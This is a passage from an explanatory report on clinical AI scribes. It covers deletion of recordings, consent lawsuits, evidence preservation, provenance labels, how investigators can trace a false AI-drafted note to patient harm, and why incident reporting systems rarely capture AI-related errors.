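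Patients have good reasons to want recordings and transcripts deleted, however. A consultation may cover drug use, mental illness or the health of relatives who never agreed to a recording, a problem that *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* raises. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter critical of AI, advises patients to refuse scribes partly because the transcript remains sensitive even if the vendor deletes the audio quickly. An intruder could also steal any stored copy.

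Hospitals also have a legal motive for deleting transcripts. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* points out that a verbatim transcript can create legal exposure if it differs from the final note. According to IPCSG, malpractice fears are the main reason for deletion, and committees led by hospital lawyers usually make the decision. These lawyers see the risk of a damaging transcript more readily than the value of using transcripts to correct the product. The fear may be exaggerated, because a transcript can also show that a doctor gave the right warning. Avoiding liability is also a weaker reason for deletion than protecting privacy, since it treats the loss of relevant evidence as a benefit.

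Health systems also face lawsuits over consent to recording. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* reports that Jose Saucedo sued the San Diego health system in November 2025, alleging that a clinic recorded his July appointment without his consent. Saucedo learned of the recording from his medical notes. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording. According to KPBS (2025), the lawsuit also claims that the AI software, Abridge, automatically inserted statements that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when neither had happened.

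The audio would be the best evidence of whether Saucedo consented. According to *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*, a guide from Glacis, which sells compliance services, Sharp allegedly told him that the recording would stay on the vendor's servers for about 30 days and that nobody could delete it sooner. On that schedule, it would have been deleted before he sued unless someone had suspended the deletion. He understandably wanted the recording erased, but as a litigant he had an interest in preserving it.

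Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) challenges retention more directly. In it, three patients sue two Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, over their use of Abridge. They allege that the health systems let recordings be retained outside patients' control and gave patients no reliable way to stop the processing or require deletion. The complaint treats each recording as a separate violation and seeks $5,000 for each, or three times the actual damages if that is more. At $5,000 each, 10,000 recorded visits would cost $50 million, even if no patient had suffered a medical injury.

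Similar suits have followed elsewhere. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports one under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) describes another against Dayton Children's Hospital, which allegedly let Abridge use recordings to improve its products.

Deleting recordings quickly would not defeat the central claim in these cases, because the alleged violation occurs when the recording is made without consent. How the vendor can use the data may matter more. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a case about conversation-analysis software in which the court let an eavesdropping claim proceed because the vendor allegedly could use the data for its own purposes, and did. A hospital that wants recordings to check for errors would be safer asking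 patients to agree to that use and barring the vendor from any other. Gerke and Simon cite a chiropractor who was convicted under the federal wiretap law. His patients had agreed to be recorded for medical purposes, but he used the recordings to teach other chiropractors how to sell long courses of treatment.

*Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise. The hospital would keep the audio under restricted access until the clinician has validated the transcript, or for a short fixed period, then delete it and keep a pseudonymised transcript for audits. Staff could catch errors if they checked promptly, but the stroke in the invented case came more than a month after the visit, when the hospital would probably have deleted the audio.

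Goodman and Morgan suggest permanently removing identities from transcripts, which would help researchers measure error rates but would prevent anyone from finding the transcript of the woman who had the stroke. For transcripts that remain linked to patients, they suggest new legal protection from disclosure in lawsuits. This would give hospitals less reason to delete them, but an injured patient could lose access to the best evidence of what was said. Transcripts that authorized staff can still link to patients are more useful for investigating harm but carry a greater privacy risk.

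### The duty to preserve evidence

In US courts, a party generally has to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably anticipates litigation, which can be long before anyone files a claim. It must then suspend routine deletion, a step lawyers call a litigation hold. The duty normally extends to material that the party controls but someone else stores, so a hospital with a contractual right to its AI scribe data must also take steps to preserve the copy on the vendor's server.

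Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a court may act when a party loses electronic information because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and nothing can replace the information. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures to cure that harm. If the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence, the court may tell the jury to presume that the lost information was unfavorable to that party, or may decide the case against that party. State courts, which hear most malpractice claims, have their own rules.

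Routine deletion before anyone foresees a claim usually doesn't breach the duty to preserve evidence. The timing Goodman and Morgan describe therefore suits hospitals well, because the transcript lasts long enough for editing but is deleted before a patient would normally find a lawyer. In the invented case, the hospital knows about the stroke but has no access to the scribe data. The family doctor's clinic controls that data and may not know the stroke happened. If the clinic's vendor keeps transcripts for 90 days, a telephone call from the ward to the clinic within that period could save the evidence.

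After an incident, the clinic has to act quickly, before stored data expires. Athelas deletes expired data every night, so an administrator would need to change the retention setting that day. Insight Health cannot recover a note once its retention period has passed. Nextvisit lets users download audio, and Commure lets authorized staff access stored data for legal and audit purposes. A written preservation request to the vendor should cover the draft, prompt, version and logs as well as the recording, because a hold on the recording alone may let the rest expire.

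Patients may have little power to obtain these records. Henry, in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, reports an August 2026 ruling in *Raphael v. Mantei* in Clark County, Washington. A patient wanted the AI scribe's recording of a telehealth visit in which her doctor ended the doctor-patient relationship. The judge held that the recording served an "administrative purpose" and so fell outside the state law that gives patients access to their health information. The AMA had argued for this result, comparing recordings to dictation and handwritten notes.

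The AMA also wants such material protected from discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains evidence from the other. The ruling doesn't provide that protection. It comes from one trial court and interprets an access law, so a patient with a malpractice claim could still ask a court to order disclosure. EverHealth is more open and tells clinicians they can share a transcript as they would any other record.

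### Labels for AI-written text

With a permanent label in the chart, an investigator would at least know to look for other records. HL7, which develops standards for exchanging health data, is working on such a label. Its draft guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, builds on FHIR, a format that divides health data into units called resources, such as a document or a medication entry. Under the draft, any resource that AI has influenced must carry the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence Asserted"). HL7 also describes a separate code for dictation.

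The label does not show how much of the text AI wrote. A note that a doctor rewrote almost entirely could carry the same code as one she signed unread. The guide offers a more detailed provenance record, which HL7 describes as capturing the model used, the data it received and the output it produced. The record can also document human review. But the guide requires this record only in some circumstances, so in many cases a system could comply by attaching the label alone.

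In the invented case, the hospital doctor would learn from the label that AI had helped write the note, but not that a remark was missing. An investigator could use the provenance record to identify the model and find the transcript, if someone had kept it. Neither would help if the family doctor had pasted plain text from a phone, unless she or the record system added the label afterwards.

These labels are still at an early stage. *Healthcare AI Transparency ballot* (2025) announced a vote on the guide and a round of testing between developers in January 2026. In mid-2026, HL7's working version was still marked as a ballot draft and "not an authorized publication". Until record systems adopt something like it, investigators will usually have to ask the clinician or the vendor before the deletion date whether AI drafted a note.

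## Judging whether the draft contributed to the harm

Investigators can use drafts, transcripts and edit logs to find where a false sentence came from, but not to establish that it hurt anyone, because a wrong note has no effect on a patient until somebody acts on it. They therefore have to trace the error from the consultation to the injury, and then ask what would have happened if the note had been right.

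### What to establish, and in what order

The investigator first has to frame the question. *Scientific Evidence of Factual Causation* (Gold, Green and Sanders, 2016), a teaching module for law students, divides this into naming the suspected act and naming the outcome it may have caused. "Did the AI cause the stroke?" is too vague. For the woman with the irregular heartbeat, a usable question is whether the false entry for her blood thinner contributed to the hospital doctor leaving her without the drug, and so to her stroke.

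The investigator then establishes six things:

1. What people said in the consultation.
2. What the draft contained.
3. What the clinician signed.
4. Who read the signed record and relied on it.
5. What those readers did, or failed to do.
6. What would have happened if the note had been correct.

The investigator can answer the first three questions from provenance data. Finding out who read the note and what they did requires access logs, orders, dispensing records and interviews. An access log may show that a pharmacist opened the note, but not which line she read. Interviewing her early helps, because people who know how a case ended tend to reconstruct their reasoning to fit the outcome.

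Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, explains that an investigator can observe a patient's outcome under only one of the two conditions being compared and has to infer the other, the counterfactual. Höfler adds that the choice of comparison changes the question. An inquiry into a single injury needs to compare the signed note with a correct one, which tests whether this error mattered. Comparing it with the note the doctor would have typed herself, perhaps with her own mistakes, tests whether the clinic should be using the software.

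### Why several parties can each be a cause

Under the usual test of causation, the but-for test, an act is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) similarly defines a cause of a disease as something that was necessary for the disease to occur when it did, with other conditions held fixed.

A necessary condition doesn't have to be enough by itself. Flipping a switch lights a room only if the bulb and wiring work, so Gold and colleagues call the switch *a* cause of the light, not *the* cause. They call all the necessary conditions together a causal set, and a contributing cause is any member of that set. Because every member is necessary, the test can't divide responsibility into percentages, and finding one cause doesn't rule out another.

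Contributing factors are a wider category than causes. A review should record a clinic schedule that leaves two minutes for checking, even if nobody can show that the doctor would have caught the error with ten minutes.

The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to cause the harm. Gold and colleagues use the example of two careless campers whose fires merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so neither passes the test, but the law treats both as causes. Similarly, suppose the note and an outdated medication list both show a drug as current, and either would have convinced the next reader. Correcting only one would have changed nothing, so an investigator who tests each entry separately would clear both.

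### The tacrolimus example

In the case Yazdany described, the AI scribe recorded a decision to stop tacrolimus as "Continue tacrolimus." She reported no resulting harm. The two versions of the story below both begin with that false line. Everything else in them is invented, including the signature, the pharmacist, the order system and the injury.

| | Pharmacist relies on the note | Order system shows the drug stopped |
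|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Clinician tells the patient to stop | Clinician tells the patient to stop |
| Draft and signed record | "Continue tacrolimus" | "Continue tacrolimus" |
| Prescription | Still active, because the clinician forgot to cancel it | Cancelled during the visit |
| Who relied on the note | A pharmacist handling an automatic refill request | Nobody |
| What happened | The pharmacist sends the refill and tells the patient to carry on, and her kidneys get worse | The pharmacist sees the cancellation and refuses the refill, but her kidneys get worse from earlier damage |
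| With a correct note | The pharmacist would have refused the refill | The same outcome |
| Conclusion | The false line contributed to the later damage | The false line did not contribute |

In the version where the pharmacist relies on the note, several acts pass the but-for test. The patient would have stopped the drug if the model had recorded the decision correctly, if the clinician had corrected the line before signing, if the clinician had cancelled the prescription, or if the pharmacist had asked her what the clinician had said. The draft was therefore a cause, even though the vendor could truthfully say that the uncancelled prescription was one too.

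Judging the size of the harm also requires care. This patient already had side effects when she came to the clinic, and the note can't have caused those. Gold and colleagues compare such cases to an ambulance that crashes on the way to hospital, where the driver is responsible only for the additional injuries. The investigator should therefore compare the patient's kidney tests from the day of the visit with later ones.

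Other causes, such as dehydration or another medicine, could also explain the later damage. Gold and colleagues call these competing causes, and point out that they are easier to exclude when little time passes between the suspected cause and the injury. *Medicolegal Causation Investigation of Bacterial Endocarditis Associated with an Oral Surgery Practice* weighs them by dividing the risk from the suspected cause by the risk from the alternatives. In that case, the risk from the suspected cause was 0.37%, because 14 of the practice's 3,756 patients had developed the heart infection. For tacrolimus, the investigator would compare the risk of kidney damage in similar patients who stayed on the drug with the risk from the other plausible causes. A high level of tacrolimus in the patient's blood would be further evidence that the drug caused the damage.

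In the version where the order system shows the drug stopped, the false line and the kidney injury are unrelated, though an investigator who found both in the same chart could easily connect them. The false line is a near miss, but it's still in the chart, where a later AI summary could pick it up. Lee, an emergency physician, calls this "laundered history" in the talk *AI in Clinical Practice*. A doctor at another hospital could read that summary months later and restart the drug.

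A transcript is strong evidence in such a case, but only about part of the causal chain. Höfler observes that there is usually no objective way to tell from one patient what caused an outcome. Ballistics is given as an exception, because a bullet can be matched to a gun, but even then the victim might have died of heart failure as the shot was fired. Similarly, a transcript can trace "Continue tacrolimus" to the language model, but the investigator still needs the dispensing record and the blood tests to connect that line to the injury.

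### The chain as a product of probabilities

For a clinic that wants to prevent the next injury, it helps to write the chain as a multiplication:

Probability of harm = P(error in draft) × P(missed at signing) × P(relied on) × P(not caught later) × P(harm)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier events in the chain have happened. The example below uses invented numbers to trace serious medication errors through 100,000 visits.

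| Link | Probability | Visits remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The draft contains a serious medication error | 2% | 2,000 |
| The clinician misses it at signing | 50% | 1,000 |
| Someone relies on it | 20% | 200 |
| Nobody catches it later | 30% | 60 |
| The patient comes to harm | 10% | 6 |

Halving any link in the chain halves the harm, so the best target is the link that the clinic can reduce by the largest proportion, which may not be the software. The next table compares five possible changes, again with invented effects.

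| Change | Effect on the link | Harms per 100,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 6 |
| A better model makes fewer errors | 2% to 1.5% | 4.5 |
| Clinicians get more time to review drafts | 50% to 40% | 4.8 |
| Readers see the current order status beside the note | 20% to 5% | 1.5 |
| Pharmacists confirm drug changes with patients | 30% to 15% | 3 |
| Patients have blood tests sooner | 10% to 8% | 4.8 |

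Showing the order status lowers harm most here because it removes three-quarters of the reliance on wrong notes, even though it doesn't correct any drafts. A clinic with different figures might get a different answer, but it would have to estimate every link to find out, and the published research is mostly about the first two links.

The links also affect each other. Suppose a new model halves the error rate to 1%, but clinicians trust it more and miss 80% of the remaining errors instead of 50%. Harm falls only to 4.8 per 100,000, instead of the 3 expected from the better model alone. The chain can also branch. As Lee points out, an error in one note may spread to the problem list, a disease registry and later summaries. If three people encounter the error independently, with the same chances of relying on it and catching it, the expected harm nearly triples to about 18.

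These figures are forecasts, and using them to dismiss an injury that has already happened would be a mistake. Six in 100,000 is a low risk for a patient about to see her doctor. But once records show that the draft was wrong, that the clinician missed the error and that the pharmacist relied on the draft without anyone stepping in, only the link between the drug and the kidney damage remains uncertain. The rarity of the whole sequence has no bearing on that link.

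### Whether AI notes cause more harm than human notes

A transcript can settle whether the model turned "stop" into "continue" at one visit. It can't settle whether patients would be safer if clinicians wrote their own notes. Answering that requires the rate of harm in two comparable groups of visits, one with AI-drafted notes and one with human notes. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the rate ratio, RR. The share of harm in the AI group that exceeds what human notes would have produced is then:

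Excess fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

If there were 6 harms per 100,000 visits with AI drafts and 4 with human notes, the risk ratio (RR) would be 1.5 and the excess fraction would be 0.5 / 1.5, or one-third. Two of the six harms would be excess, but we couldn't tell from the formula which two.

The chance that the AI draft caused a patient's injury may be higher than one in three, so it would be misleading to give her that figure as the probability. *Epidemiological evidence in law* (Broadbent, 2015), a philosopher's commentary on a South Korean tobacco case, treats the same fraction as only a lower bound on the probability of causation. Smoking can cause lung cancer in someone who would have developed it anyway, and a wrong AI draft can injure someone whom a wrong human note would also have injured. Transcripts might show that all six harms in the example came from the model's errors, even though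 a return to human notes would lower the total by only two. The software could also have injured this patient even if it made care safer on average.

Even the lower bound depends on the patient being typical of the group. Gold and colleagues show that an average ratio of about 1.5 could reflect a fivefold risk in a tenth of people and a ratio of only 1.1 in everyone else. If that tenth were the patients seen with an interpreter, the excess fraction would be 80% for them and 9% for the rest.

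Nobody appears to have measured the two harm rates. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) is the closest to a direct test. In this randomized trial, 238 physicians used one of two scribes or continued as usual for two months. Physicians used the scribes in about 15,000 visits, and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. That is reassuring about frequent, obvious harm but provides little evidence about rare harm. At the invented rate of 6 per 100,000, we would expect about one harm in that many visits, and the true rate could be several times higher or lower. Reliably distinguishing 6 from 4 per 100,000 would take roughly two million visits in each group.

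*The impact of nuance DAX ambient listening AI documentation*, an earlier study of 99 clinicians, found no quantifiable effect on patient safety. It counted only the safety events that people had reported as related to the scribe, so it would miss an injury that nobody connected to a note.

Clinicians' feedback is more useful for identifying types of error than for measuring harm. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 50,123 visits at the University of California, San Francisco, where clinicians could comment on each draft. They left written comments on 467 drafts, and one physician wrote 151 of the comments. After the researchers removed groups of comments unrelated to safety, 72 of the remaining 390 (18.5%) concerned medication errors. This is a share of comments, not an error rate. Of the 470 physicians, 415 left no comments, and the researchers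 caution that physicians may correct errors without reporting them. Still, the comments make it more plausible that the tacrolimus error was not an isolated event.

*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,302 annual check-ups in Massachusetts, in groups matched for age, sex, race and earlier depression. Notes made with AI scribes described more psychiatric symptoms. Yet clinicians recorded a depression diagnosis, prescribed an antidepressant or made a mental health referral in 14% of visits with an AI scribe, compared with 17% of visits with a human scribe and 17% with no scribe. After adjustment, the odds of clinicians taking any of these actions were 17% lower with an AI scribe than with no scribe.

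This difference in care may or may not have hurt anyone. Most of it came from diagnosis codes, while prescriptions and referrals barely differed. The researchers also had no data on individual clinicians, so those who adopted scribes early may already have practiced differently. But they suggest that automating the note might make clinicians less active, which fits Coiera and Fraile-Navarro's concern about losing the thinking that goes into writing. Yazdany still writes her own assessments and plans for that reason. If the concern is justified, AI scribes could contribute to harm through notes that contain no errors, and an investigator who looked only for false sentences would miss that contribution.

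### When the note leaves something out

When a draft leaves something out, a later reader can't point to the line she relied on, as the pharmacist in the tacrolimus example could. Maxim Topaz gave Medical Economics (2025) the example of a patient who mentions chest pain that never reaches the note. Suppose a second doctor reads this note and doesn't order an ECG, and the patient then has a heart attack. The doctor can't recall the omission influencing her decision, because the note never told her about the chest pain.

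To decide which omissions count, the investigator first needs to ask whether a competent clinician would have recorded the missing information. The but-for test can't separate real failures from ordinary omissions, because every note leaves out most of what people said, and almost any remark might have changed someone's care by luck. A competent clinician would have recorded the chest pain, but probably not a passing remark about a new kitten, even if the kitten later turned out to explain a rash.

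It must then be plausible that the second doctor would have seen the missing fact and acted differently. Her own note may help show this. If she wrote "no cardiac symptoms reported", she probably took the omission to mean that the patient had none. If she asked about chest pain herself and the patient denied it, the omission probably made little difference. Her later statement that she would have ordered the tracing is weak evidence, since almost any doctor would say so after a heart attack.

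A hospital could get better evidence by giving the original note to one group of doctors and a corrected version to another, without telling either group how the case ended. Suppose 20 of 100 doctors order the tracing after reading the original note, and 70 of 100 order it after reading the corrected one. Then about 50 of the 80 who didn't order it, or 62.5%, would have ordered it if the note had included the chest pain. This estimate assumes that no doctor would order the tracing only when the chest pain was missing from the note. It also assumes that doctors behave in a test as they do in a clinic, where they may read less carefully.

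Some omissions are easier to judge because they leave a false statement in the note. The hospital doctor treating the woman with the irregular heartbeat relied on the entry that wrongly listed her blood thinner as current. If the note had contained no medication list, the doctor might have noticed the gap and asked her.

Missing reasoning is harder to investigate. Yazdany compares two of her lupus treatment plans, one written before she used a scribe and one after. Both raise the dose of the same drug, but only the older plan explains what to do if stomach symptoms return. A colleague who had only the newer plan might keep a patient on the higher dose after those symptoms returned. An investigator would find nothing false in the note, and the transcript would help only if Yazdany had explained the fallback aloud.

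## Reviewing the incident inside the hospital

A hospital usually reviews an event because someone has filed an incident report, a short form about an adverse event or near miss. When an AI draft has contributed to harm, the person filling in the form often wasn't at the consultation and has no reason to doubt the note.

### From report to action

In US hospitals, a serious event typically passes through five stages. The table applies them to the invented case of the woman who had a stroke after her chart wrongly listed her blood thinner as current.

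| Stage | What staff do | How they can miss the AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Report | A nurse or doctor describes the event and picks a category | The nurse picks "medication", because the patient went without a drug she needed |
| Triage | A patient safety manager rates the event and decides how deeply to investigate | The manager takes the stroke for a complication of her heart condition |
| Root cause analysis | A small team reconstructs the event and asks why each step happened | The team interviews hospital staff, but the family doctor's clinic used the scribe |
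| Action | Managers change something and check whether it worked | The hospital reminds its doctors to ask about medicines, and the scribe goes on omitting such remarks |
| Sharing | The hospital sends its findings to a patient safety organization, which collects reports from many providers | The shared report describes a medication error and doesn't mention AI |

At triage, managers choose a few events to investigate in depth, usually those that did the most harm. *Aligning Patient Safety Event Reporting*, from the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, sorts serious events under headings that include procedures, products or devices, and the provision of care. The stroke would probably fall under the provision of care, which gives a reviewer no particular reason to ask who drafted the note.

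Actual harm is a poor guide to the importance of a software error. In one version of the tacrolimus example, the pharmacist refused the refill and the false line hurt nobody, so a manager might close the report the same day. But a product that once wrote "continue" for "stop" could make the same error in any clinic that uses it. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the largest US health system, asks its managers to score the harm an event did, the harm it could have done, and how likely it is to recur. For an error in an AI draft, that likelihood depends partly on how many clinicians use the product.

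The Joint Commission expects a hospital to finish analyzing the most serious events within 45 business days, or about nine weeks. The vendor may have deleted the transcript by then, so the manager needs to send a preservation request at triage, before anyone has decided whether the event needs a full analysis.

The root cause analysis team then builds a timeline from the chart and interviews. The team should ask whether AI drafted any of the documents that influenced a decision, including those from outside the hospital. In the invented case, the hospital would need the clinic's cooperation to find out.

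Patient safety specialists rank the actions that come out of a review by how much they depend on people remembering to do something. Training, reminders and new policies, such as a memo telling doctors to read drafts carefully, are weak. Changes that make the error difficult to commit are stronger, such as a record system that won't accept a signature until the doctor has confirmed each medication change. The hospital can't repair the model, so it also has to report the finding to the vendor.

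### Whether the forms can record AI

US hospitals can describe events in a standard way using the Common Formats, published by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The formats cover near misses and unsafe conditions as well as harm. AHRQ defines an unsafe condition as a circumstance that makes a patient safety event more likely, so a hospital could report, before anyone is hurt, that an AI scribe often omits stopped medicines.

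Hospitals can use the formats to record an AI scribe as health information technology, a category AHRQ added to the device module in 2010. That category is too broad to separate a scribe's omission from a frozen ordering screen. AHRQ (2025) also lists harm from AI among the areas where it could improve data collection, which suggests that national data don't yet measure it well. A hospital should check whether its form has a field for AI and, if not, name the product in the written description.

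Inspectors from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Office of Inspector General searched a VA reporting system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year and found no mention of AI. Yet staff were using AI to write notes, according to the office's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). Staff had shared 135 prompts for the VA's two general-purpose chat tools on an internal app, and the inspectors classed 56 of the prompts as being for clinical notes and 17 for summaries.

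The VA's system for reporting patient safety events had no category for AI, and nobody could identify AI-written notes afterwards. The AI lead at the VA's patient safety center told VA OIG inspectors that a manager may file an event under the patient's outcome without identifying the AI tool's part in it. In 2025, the center asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, to add AI to the list of causes, but got no formal decision. The inspectors first warned of the risk in January 2026, in *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The center now plans to add an AI category, teach staff to report AI-related events, and recognize AI as a contributing factor in root cause analyses. The VA aims to finish this work by April 2027.

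An AI category in incident reports helps only if the person reporting suspects AI. MedStar Health, a health system in the Baltimore–Washington area, already lets staff flag AI in its reports. Raj Ratwani, a MedStar safety researcher, calls this "a weak solution" in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, because staff may blame a problem on something else. The hospital doctor in the invented case saw an ordinary medication list and would have had little reason to suspect AI.

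Medicare now gives clinicians credit for creating such a field. The activity, described in MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*, covers "AI-attributable events", including near misses, and includes documenting a process for finding the cause. But the word "attributable" may lead staff to judge causation before anyone has investigated. They could more easily answer whether AI drafted any document involved. Better still, the record system could fill in the answer from a permanent label like the one HL7 is developing.

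### How few errors clinicians report

Clinicians seldom report the errors they notice. At the University of California, San Francisco, physicians could comment on a draft inside the scribe app, which takes much less effort than filing an incident report. Yet Dai and colleagues found only 467 comments across 50,123 encounters, from 55 of the 470 physicians. They judged 390 of these comments to be related to safety.

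The 18% omission rate from the Davis pilot gives a rough idea of how many errors went unmentioned:

50,123 × 0.18 ≈ 9,022 drafts with an omission

390 / 9,022 ≈ 4.3%

On these figures, physicians left about four comments for every 100 drafts with an omission, but this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The 18% comes from a different hospital, where volunteers rated their own notes from memory. Of the 390 comments, 61 were about wording and references to patients and 34 were about formatting and organization, not omissions. Without those 95, the rate falls to 3.3 per 100.

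The choice of error rate matters more, as the next table shows.

| Assumed share of drafts with an error | Drafts affected | 390 comments as a share of these |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3%, the Davis rate for serious errors | 2,657 | 14.7% |
| 18%, the Davis rate for omissions | 9,022 | 4.3% |
| 31.3%, the rate for any error in Fox's audit | 15,688 | 2.5% |

The 14.7% is a high estimate because it treats every comment as a report of a serious error. Even at that rate, physicians would have left more than four-fifths of such errors unreported, though they may have corrected many of them.

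The comments are also an unreliable guide to where the problems are. One group of 67 comments concerned sleep medicine, and the researchers traced it to a single specialist who commented often. The group still appeared when they limited each physician to ten comments. A hospital that ranked departments by number of complaints might therefore investigate a department because one conscientious doctor there reports problems often.

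Safety problems were underreported long before AI scribes. Classen, Longhurst and Thomas (2023), in *Bending the patient safety curve*, cite studies in which voluntary reports and manual root cause analyses detected less than 10% of safety problems. Errors in AI drafts are probably even harder to detect this way, because a fluent note gives the next reader little reason to report anything.

### What a count of zero means

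Ontario officials said in 2026 that they had no reports of patient harm linked to the roughly 5,000 physicians in the province who use AI scribes. They were responding to an audit that gave good reason to expect errors. *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, a blog post by the malpractice firm Gluckstein Lawyers, reports the officials' statement, and Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* also says there were no known cases.

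The audit, the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), examined how the province had approved 20 scribes for doctors to buy. The purchasing agency gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals checked the resulting notes. All 20 approved products made mistakes:

- Nine fabricated content. One note said "no masses found", although nobody in the recording had discussed masses.
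- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test, and six of these did so in both.

Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points available, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. A product could score zero for accuracy and still win approval. The vendors also produced the notes without supervision. They attested that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result, so the test may have overstated the products' performance.

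Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports that Stephen Crawford, the responsible minister, objected that the errors found in the audit arose in testing and not with real patients. Will Falk, a health consultant, told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the evaluation was several years old and that newer scribes are better. These are fair objections to using the audit to estimate today's error rate, and two recordings would be too few for that anyway, but they don't show that no patients have been harmed.

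An absence of reports is good evidence of safety only if harm would probably have been reported. Suppose Ontario's 5,000 physicians each sign 2,000 AI-drafted notes a year, and 6 in every 100,000 notes contribute to harm, the invented rate used earlier. That would be 600 cases of harm a year. The next table, also with invented numbers, shows how many of them would reach the officials.

| Step | Probability | Harms remaining |
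|---|---|---|
| Someone recognizes the injury as an adverse event | 50% | 300 |
| They suspect the note | 10% | 30 |
| They learn that AI drafted it | 20% | 6 |
| Their report of the AI's part reaches the officials | 10% | 0.6 |

If the reports are independent, the chance of receiving none when 0.6 are expected is e^−0.6, or about 55%. The officials could truthfully say that they knew of no harm in a year when 600 patients were hurt. If each of the last three probabilities doubled, the officials would expect 4.8 reports, and the chance of receiving none would fall below 1%, so receiving none would be strong evidence against a harm rate that high.

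Ontario's real figures could be far better than these. But until officials can show how a harmed patient's case would reach them, their count of zero is weak evidence that no one was harmed. When the VA inspectors' own search found no cases, they treated that as a sign that the department could not detect AI-related events.

Patients can also provide evidence. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, which summarizes a Guardian story, reports that patients in England often notice scribe errors first. Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, described a scribe that dropped the word "null" from the result "null demyelination", making it appear that a patient had nerve damage. Another scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Hospitals could miss such cases if they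 count only staff reports, so they should also search patients' complaints and requests to correct the record.

### "Human error" as a finding

When a review does uncover a false AI-drafted entry, it may not look beyond the last person who handled it. In 2025, a healthy man in his twenties in London was invited to an eye screening for people with diabetes, though he didn't have the disease. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the invitation probably came from a false entry in his medical record. His general practice used Annie, an Anima Health tool that summarizes incoming documents for a member of staff to check.

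The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The summary instead described chest pain from likely heart disease, as well as type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses. It gave the hospital's name and address as "Health Hospital", "456 Care Road", "Health City". A nurse questioned the diabetes diagnosis at a blood test the day after the man opened the letter. He worried briefly but came to no physical harm, so this was a near miss.

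Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the National Health Service (NHS), called the incident a "one-off case of human error". Noble said the employee checking the summary noticed the mistake and began to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" if the AI produces completely inaccurate summaries.

Noble may be right about the last step, but that doesn't explain why the software turned tonsillitis into heart disease. The address, "456 Care Road", looks like placeholder text. The model might have copied a sample document from its instructions, or made up a letter because it couldn't read the real one. Anima Health didn't answer Nolan's questions. No one can know whether the error was a one-off without checking other records. The practice could search its charts for the address, and the company could do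 the same for its other customers.

The VA teaches its investigators that every human error has a preceding cause and that they must look for it. Applying that rule to the London case raises further questions.

| Finding | Next question | Possible action |
|---|---|---|
| The employee saved the wrong version | Why could they still file a draft they had begun to correct? | The software keeps the original for investigators but no longer allows anyone to file it |
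| The employee was distracted | How many documents were they checking, and who interrupted them? | The practice sets aside uninterrupted time |
| The summary was false | What did the model receive, and has it written the same text elsewhere? | The vendor searches for other cases and corrects the fault |

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studied accidents involving automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had limited control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. The London employee only partly fits this description. They presumably had no say in how Annie worked, and the official explanation mentions only their slip. But they controlled which version they saved, and had already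 seen that the original was wrong.

Many doctors think the person who signs should answer for the text. Gluckstein Lawyers quote Paul Forman, a family physician in Ontario, as saying in response to the audit that "responsibility ultimately still rests with the physician". The board chair of Doctors Manitoba, a physicians' association, also said doctors remain responsible for the accuracy of their documentation. There are good reasons for this view. The signer usually attended the visit and is the only person who can compare the draft with what happened. If the vendor, the hospital and the doctor share the job of checking, each may assume that another has done it.

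This argument is strongest when the signer could easily have caught the error, such as an invented physical examination in a note of their own telephone call. It is weaker for an omission in the last of 26 notes, or for a summary of a hospital stay in which the signer had no part. Most physicians missed each planted error in the Baltimore–Washington simulation, so a hospital that relies on the signature as its main safeguard should expect that safeguard to fail often. The root cause analysis should list the decision to rely on the signature as a contributing factor.

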